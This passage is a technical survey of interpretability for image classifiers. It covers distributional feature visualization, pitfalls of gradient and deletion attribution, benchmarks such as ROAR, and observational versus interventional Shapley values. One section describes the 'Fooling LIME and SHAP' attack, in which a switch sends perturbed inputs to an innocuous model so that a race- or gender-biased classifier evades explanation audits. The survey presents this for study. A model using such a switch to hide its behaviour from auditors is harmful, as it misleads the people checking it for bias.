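Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the search for one best image with a probability distribution. They look for the distribution $q$ that stays as close as possible to the natural image distribution, $p(x)$, while raising the unit's average activation to at least $m$:

$$\min_q\ \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_q[s(x)] \ge m$$

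The KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_q[\log(q(x)/p(x))]$, is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The solution is

$$q_\beta(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_p\left[e^{\beta s(x)}\right]$$

with $\beta \ge 0$ chosen so that the average activation is exactly $m$. To see why, take any other distribution $q$ and substitute the formula for $q_\beta$ into the definition of the divergence:

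$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_\beta) = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_q[s(x)] + \log Z$$

The left side can't be negative, and the average activation is at least $m$, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) \ge \beta m - \log Z$$

The two sides are equal only when $q = q_\beta$, so no other distribution that meets the target is as close to $p$.

Suppose 90 per cent of natural images give the unit an activation of 0, 9 per cent give 1 and 1 per cent give 2. With $\beta = 3$, the shares become about 13, 27 and 60 per cent. Images that activate the unit strongly become much more common, but the relative frequencies of images with the same activation don't change.

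The formula also clarifies the older methods, which maximise $s(x) - \lambda R(x)$. This finds the most probable image under a distribution proportional to $e^{s(x) - \lambda R(x)}$, so the penalty acts as a crude substitute for $p(x)$. Zhou and colleagues object that the most probable image can be atypical, just as all heads is the most probable sequence from a coin biased towards heads, even though most long sequences include some tails.

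The single peak of a distribution can show what excites a unit more clearly than a typical sample does. Suppose images have 3,072 independent Gaussian values with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the unit measures one pattern of length 1. Tilting the distribution until the average activation is $5\sigma$ moves its centre by $5\sigma$ along that pattern. The image at the centre shows only the pattern, but in a typical sample the shift accounts for less than 1 per cent of the squared length. You would have to compare many samples to see what the tilting had added.

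We can also use $\beta$ to quantify the dilemma over priors. In the earlier camera-noise calculation, a small perturbation lowered an image's log density by about 730. If it raised a unit's activation by 10, the tilted distribution would favour the perturbed image over the original only when $\beta$ exceeded about 73. The pictures therefore stay natural when $\beta$ is low, but a very high $\beta$ brings back the images an unrestricted search finds.

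Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model in place of $p(x)$ to draw samples. At each denoising step, their method, EnergyDPS, predicts the finished image and pushes it in the direction that raises the activation. They tested it on DINOv3, an image model trained without labels, using features that a sparse autoencoder variant had found in one layer. They tuned EnergyDPS, MACO and DiffExplainer (which steers a diffusion model through text prompts) to reach similar activations on 100 randomly chosen features.

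| Method | Average activation | Image-quality score (QualiCLIP) | Human rating, 1 to 4 | GPT-5.4 rating | Gemini rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.5 | 0.42 | 1.92 | 2.09 | 2.57 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.3 | 0.33 | 1.95 | 2.14 | 1.90 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.2 | 0.58 | 2.92 | 2.90 | 3.09 |

Four people and two AI models judged how clearly each set of four images showed a shared concept, and all six rated EnergyDPS highest. But a clear concept may not be the correct one, and a diffusion model trained on realistic images tends to produce recognisable objects. The ratings also don't show whether people could predict the feature's response to a new photograph. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-image prior may miss unnatural evidence that the model uses.

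In one of their own experiments, they also steered the sampling towards images that CLIP matched to a fixed text prompt. Across four examples, the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7 while the match to the prompt rose from 4.2 to 40.8, and the content of the images changed markedly. Images with almost the same activation can therefore lead to quite different interpretations of one feature, depending on what else guides the search.

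## What attribution methods measure on altered images

An attribution method scores how much each pixel or region of a photograph contributed to a network's output. The scores usually depend on how the network responds to altered copies of the photograph. A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes in every direction of pixel space, including directions in which photographs hardly vary, and deletion methods blank out parts of the image. So a network's odd behaviour on unnatural images can affect the explanation of how it classified an ordinary photograph.

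### Adding the same function to every logit

A simple attribution method takes the gradient of one class's logit, $\nabla_x z_y(x)$, and displays its size at each pixel. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that such a map need not reflect how the network tells classes apart. As noted earlier, adding any function of the image, $g(x)$, to all the logits leaves the class probabilities unchanged, because a common factor cancels in the softmax:

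$$\frac{\exp(z_y + g)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k + g)} = \frac{e^{g}\exp(z_y)}{e^{g}\sum_k \exp(z_k)} = q_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The gradient of the logit, however, becomes $\nabla_x z_y + \nabla_x g$. Since $g$ can be anything, so can the map.

Suppose an image has two pixels, and the logits are $2x_1$ for "cat" and $-2x_1$ for "dog". Only the first pixel affects the probabilities. Adding $50x_2$ to both logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it changes the gradient of the "cat" logit from (2, 0) to (2, 50). A map of this gradient now marks the second pixel as 25 times as important as the first.

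Deletion tests that measure the drop in a logit have the same fault. If blanking a region lowers every logit by 5, the region scores as important even though no probability has changed. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend measuring probabilities or accuracy instead.

The gradient of the log-probability doesn't depend on $g$, but it almost vanishes when the network is confident, which is also why attacks on the cross-entropy loss can fail. In the example, the gradient of the difference between the two logits is (4, 0) regardless of $g$ or the network's confidence, so it is a better choice for explaining why the network scored one class above another.

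Even a gradient that ignores $g$ can be misleading. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that a tiny, rapid ripple in the loss can greatly change its gradient. Adding $0.001\sin(10{,}000\,s)$ to the loss, where $s$ is the sum of the pixel values, changes the loss by at most 0.001 but each pixel's gradient by up to 10. Ordinary training may never produce such a ripple, but the example shows that two networks with nearly identical outputs can have very different gradients.

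In practice, how well an attribution method performs also depends on which output it explains. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that methods based on class activation maps, which use a network's activations at each position, tended to do better with probabilities. Methods that add up gradients along a path did better with logits, and results for simple gradient methods fluctuated between the two.

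### Why gradient maps often look sensible

Logit gradients often highlight the object in the picture, which is puzzling if they can be arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits also act as a hidden model of what images of each class look like, as in the joint energy-based model, and that gradients look sensible when this model is accurate.

To test this, they trained four versions of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. One used score matching, which makes the gradient of each logit resemble the gradient of the true log density of that class. Up to a constant, it adds this penalty to the loss:

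$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{tr}\left(\nabla_x^2 z_y(x)\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\|\nabla_x z_y(x)\|_2^2\right]$$

The first term is the sum of the logit's second derivatives, and it is low when photographs lie at peaks of the logit. The second term is low when the logit is nearly flat around the photographs. "Anti-score matching" increases the first term, and the last version penalises only the size of the gradient. Srinivas and Fleuret then synthesised images by gradient ascent on the logits and used a separately trained network to label them.

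| Training | Accuracy on photographs | Synthesised images given the intended label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Anti-score matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Gradient penalty only | 76.60% | 80.07% |

Score matching and the gradient penalty also gave the clearest gradient maps, and anti-score matching the noisiest. This fits the hypothesis, but the network with only a gradient penalty produced the best images, although it wasn't trained to model them. Score matching penalises the gradient too, so smoother logits could explain both improvements. The hidden model in the ordinary network's logits was poor, since it gave noisy images a higher probability than real photographs.

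Another test used each network's map to choose the least relevant pixels of an image, replaced those pixels with the image's average value, and measured the ordinary network's accuracy. The ordinary network was more accurate when the pixels were chosen using maps from the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks than when they were chosen using its own maps. A map can therefore do well on this test by showing which parts of photographs matter to classifiers in general, even if it comes from a different network.

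### Gradients of robust models

Adversarially trained networks also have gradients that people find meaningful. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, attribute this to a low sensitivity to changes that leave the image manifold. Let $f$ be one output of the network, and add tiny noise $u$ with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. The output changes by about $u \cdot \nabla f$, so the average squared change is $\sigma^2\|\nabla f\|^2$. If one keeps only the part of the noise at right angles to the manifold, $u_{\text{off}}$, it is $\sigma^2\|\nabla_{\text{off}} f\|^2$. Hence

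$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\right]} \approx \frac{\|\nabla_{\text{off}} f\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2}$$

The left side measures how much of the network's sensitivity to noise comes from off-manifold changes, and the right side is the share of the gradient's squared length that comes from its off-manifold component. If either side is small, the other is small too.

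Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju argue that a network needs some sensitivity along the manifold to tell photographs apart, but can lose its sensitivity to other changes without becoming less accurate. This would explain why robustness methods reduce off-manifold sensitivity most, even though they usually treat all directions alike.

Their experiments on CIFAR-10 fit this argument. As they strengthened the robustness term in training, sensitivity to off-manifold noise fell first, while sensitivity along the manifold stayed roughly constant. When they strengthened it further, sensitivity along the manifold also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply. They compared each network's gradients with those of a diffusion model, which point towards more typical images of a class. The two were most similar at an intermediate level of robustness.

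The gradients could still point mostly off the manifold, because these measurements compared changes of equal size and there are far more directions off the manifold than along it. Shamir and colleagues' approximation of the manifold has 128 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions. If a change off that manifold typically had half the effect of an equally large change along it, about 85 per cent of the gradient's squared length would still come from directions off the manifold.

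Resemblance to a diffusion model's gradient also doesn't show how a network tells classes apart, because a change can make a picture look more like a typical cat without making it look less like a dog. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju use the comparison because nobody knows the gradients of a perfect classifier. They prove that those gradients would ignore the background if the background were unrelated to the label. But in a dataset with many classes, the background often helps predict the label, so even a perfect classifier's gradient map might cover the whole picture.

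### Blanked pixels are unnatural too

Deletion methods cover part of an image with a grey patch and measure how the output changes, without using gradients. The patch is unnatural, so a drop in accuracy could mean that the covered region was informative or that the patch disrupted the network's output.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this second effect can be. They replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour, and a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68 per cent to 0.5 per cent. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53 per cent, so lost information accounts for only about 13 points of the 76-point drop.

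The ROAR benchmark (remove and retrain) deletes the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest from every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures that network's accuracy. The lower the accuracy, the better the method scores. Plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients (which adds up gradients along a line from a black image to the photograph) did no better than choosing pixels at random. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which combine the gradients of many noisy copies of an image, did much better.

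Retraining removes one problem but creates others. The new network isn't the one whose decisions need explaining, and *GANMEX* (2020) notes that ROAR therefore reveals more about which features matter in the dataset. If two regions contain the same information, deleting the one the original network used may have no effect, because the new network can learn to use the other. The new network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out.

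The shape of the deleted area also affects accuracy after retraining. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, deleted half of each picture in a set of bird photographs, without using any information about a network. Retrained accuracy was 70.99 per cent after deleting scattered pixels, but only 28.15 per cent after deleting a single rectangle. Deleting scattered pixels removes less information because their neighbours look much the same.

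Blurring an attribution map makes the deleted area more compact but can't add information about the network. Yet in the version of their paper presented in 2026, a Gaussian blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and the score on ROAD, a variant designed to reduce such problems, in 78 of 81. This bias may explain some of the success of VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which Hooker and colleagues noticed tended to remove whole objects.

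### Filling the gap with a plausible picture

A newer approach fills the gap with an image generator. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (Cohen, Chefer and Wolf, 2025) uses Stable Diffusion to repaint the 10 to 50 per cent of an image that a map ranks highest, with a text prompt naming the network's second most likely class. The map scores only if the network switches to that class, and its score depends on whether the network's new map highlights the repainted area or places that already supported the class.

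Older tests that deleted, blurred or averaged pixels often failed to distinguish real attribution maps from random ones. For convolutional networks, they also ranked SmoothGrad first, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of an image. The new test ranked methods such as Grad-CAM higher, which uses a network's internal activations. Cohen and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad did well on the older tests because altering the scattered pixels it highlights produces especially unnatural images.

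The new test probably has biases too. Repainting a dog as a cat both removes evidence for "dog" and adds evidence for "cat", so a map that covers the dog could score well even if the network relied on the background. The method also repaints whole patches, which may favour coarse maps, as ROAR favours blurry ones. Cohen and colleagues report that their rankings agree better with people's preferences, but people can prefer a map that misrepresents the network.

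Results may also depend on which generator fills in the altered scenes. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) removed objects from scenes to compare what people and vision-language models pay attention to. It repeated the experiment on 1,306 scenes filled by a different kind of generator, and the gap between people and models remained. This check is sensible, but the two generators could share a bias.

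Even with a perfect generator, an attribution method can give little credit to a feature the network relies on. Suppose a network recognises birds by their beaks, and someone removes the beak from a photograph. A good generator will use the rest of the bird to fill in a new beak, so the output hardly changes and the beak gets little credit. The beak would get much more credit if a grey square replaced it, and which result is better depends on what one wants to know.

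### Two features that always agree

The same problem divides users of Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing credit among players. Applied to a network, it reveals the features one at a time and credits each with the change in the average output when it becomes known, averaged over all possible orders. With two features, the credit for the first is

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\right]$$

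where $v(S)$ is the average output when only the features in $S$ are known. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compare two ways to fill in the unknown features. The interventional version takes them from randomly chosen examples, regardless of the known features. The observational version uses only values that would naturally occur with the known ones.

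Let $x_1$ be 1 or −1 with equal probability, let $x_2$ always equal $x_1$, and let the network's output be $x_1$. For an input where both features are 1, the two versions give:

| Known features | Interventional average | Observational average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Credit for $x_1$** | **1** | **½** |
| **Credit for $x_2$** | **0** | **½** |

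The versions differ only when $x_2$ alone is known. The interventional version then fills in $x_1$ at random, so half the time the network receives an impossible input, with $x_1 = -1$ and $x_2 = 1$. The observational version sets $x_1$ to 1, the only possible value when $x_2 = 1$.

Interventional credit measures how the output would change if someone changed one feature and left the others alone, while observational credit measures how much knowing that feature tells us about the output on natural inputs. Both results in the table are correct because they measure different things.

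Suppose the output is instead $x_1 + 1000(x_1 - x_2)$. This network gives the same output as the first on every natural input, so the observational credits are still one half each, but the interventional credits become 1,001 and −1,000. The interventional credits are a poor guide to how the network handles natural inputs, but they show a sensitivity that an attacker could exploit by changing $x_2$ alone.

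### Hiding a bias from an explanation

Someone who wants to hide what a classifier does can exploit these impossible inputs. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues attacked two popular methods in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019). LIME fits a simple linear model to a classifier's outputs on altered copies of an input. The version of SHAP they attacked estimates Shapley values by replacing features with values from a few background examples.

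The attack combines three classifiers. The biased classifier uses only a sensitive feature such as race, the innocuous classifier uses only an innocuous feature, and the third detects whether an input is real or altered. Real inputs go to the biased classifier and altered inputs go to the innocuous one. The first two results columns show the share of explanations in which the innocuous feature replaced the sensitive one as the most important. The last column shows how often the classifier built to fool SHAP agreed with the original biased classifier on real inputs.

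| Data and sensitive feature | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled | Agreement with the biased classifier (SHAP attack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal defendants, race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and crime, race | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German loan applicants, gender | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The classifiers built to fool LIME made the same predictions as the biased ones on every real input tested. Those built to fool SHAP sometimes misclassified real inputs as altered, so their bias was hidden partly because they were less biased on real data. The experiments used tables of personal data rather than images, but Geirhos and colleagues used the same kind of switch to control an image network's feature visualizations. *SHLIME* (2025) revisits the attack and again finds that LIME's altered inputs look quite different from real data.

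Interventional credit can change without a deliberate switch if two features contain the same information. In the two-feature example, a network that reads $x_2$ instead of $x_1$ gives the same output on every natural input, but all the interventional credit moves to $x_2$. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, did something similar with a network that predicted people's incomes from census data. They trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when only a person's recorded sex changed. The new network made the same predictions for 98.5 per cent of people, but its interventional credit for sex fell to zero. The two networks' observational credits were similar.

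The zero correctly shows that changing the entry for sex would not change the prediction. It would be misleading as evidence that the network treats men and women alike, since other entries, such as marital status, can reveal a person's sex. Observational credit, by contrast, can't show whether the network uses a sensitive feature directly or uses something correlated with it.

### True to the model or true to the data

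Frye and colleagues argue for the observational version because networks can behave unpredictably on impossible inputs. In one test with 20 features, all the features of a normal example had similar values, while five features of each outlier differed from the rest. A model learned to detect the outliers perfectly, so a correct explanation should give those five features the most credit. Interventional explanations failed to do this for a quarter of outliers when the data had very little noise, and for two thirds when it had more. The interventional method mixes features from different examples, which had itself created outliers. Observational explanations were wrong far less often.

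Chen and colleagues think the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict whether borrowers would default, then changed each applicant's highest-ranked features to average values, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. The test favours that ranking because both the test and the interventional method change one feature while leaving the others alone. However, a rejected applicant may want to know how such a change would affect the bank's prediction.

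In their other example, they simulated patients' responses to a drug using 40 of 1,000 genes, and trained a model that tends to select only one gene from each correlated group. Observational credit identified more of the 40 genes than interventional credit did, because it also went to genes the model had ignored. Interventional credit worked about as well when they instead trained a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. This took seconds, while the observational calculation took six hours.

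*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes a third position, in which credit depends on how the features affect each other. In the two-feature example, if $x_2$ causes $x_1$, setting $x_2$ also sets $x_1$, and each gets half the credit. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$, or something else causes both, $x_2$ gets nothing. Pixels in a photograph mostly have a common cause, the scene in front of the camera, so this approach would usually agree with the interventional version.

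*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice a source of controversy. Chen and colleagues suggest avoiding the choice by describing the input in terms of independent factors, because the two versions then give the same credit and changing one factor doesn't create an impossible input. For photographs, these factors might be the lighting, an animal's pose or the colour of its fur, which are much harder to identify and change separately than pixels.
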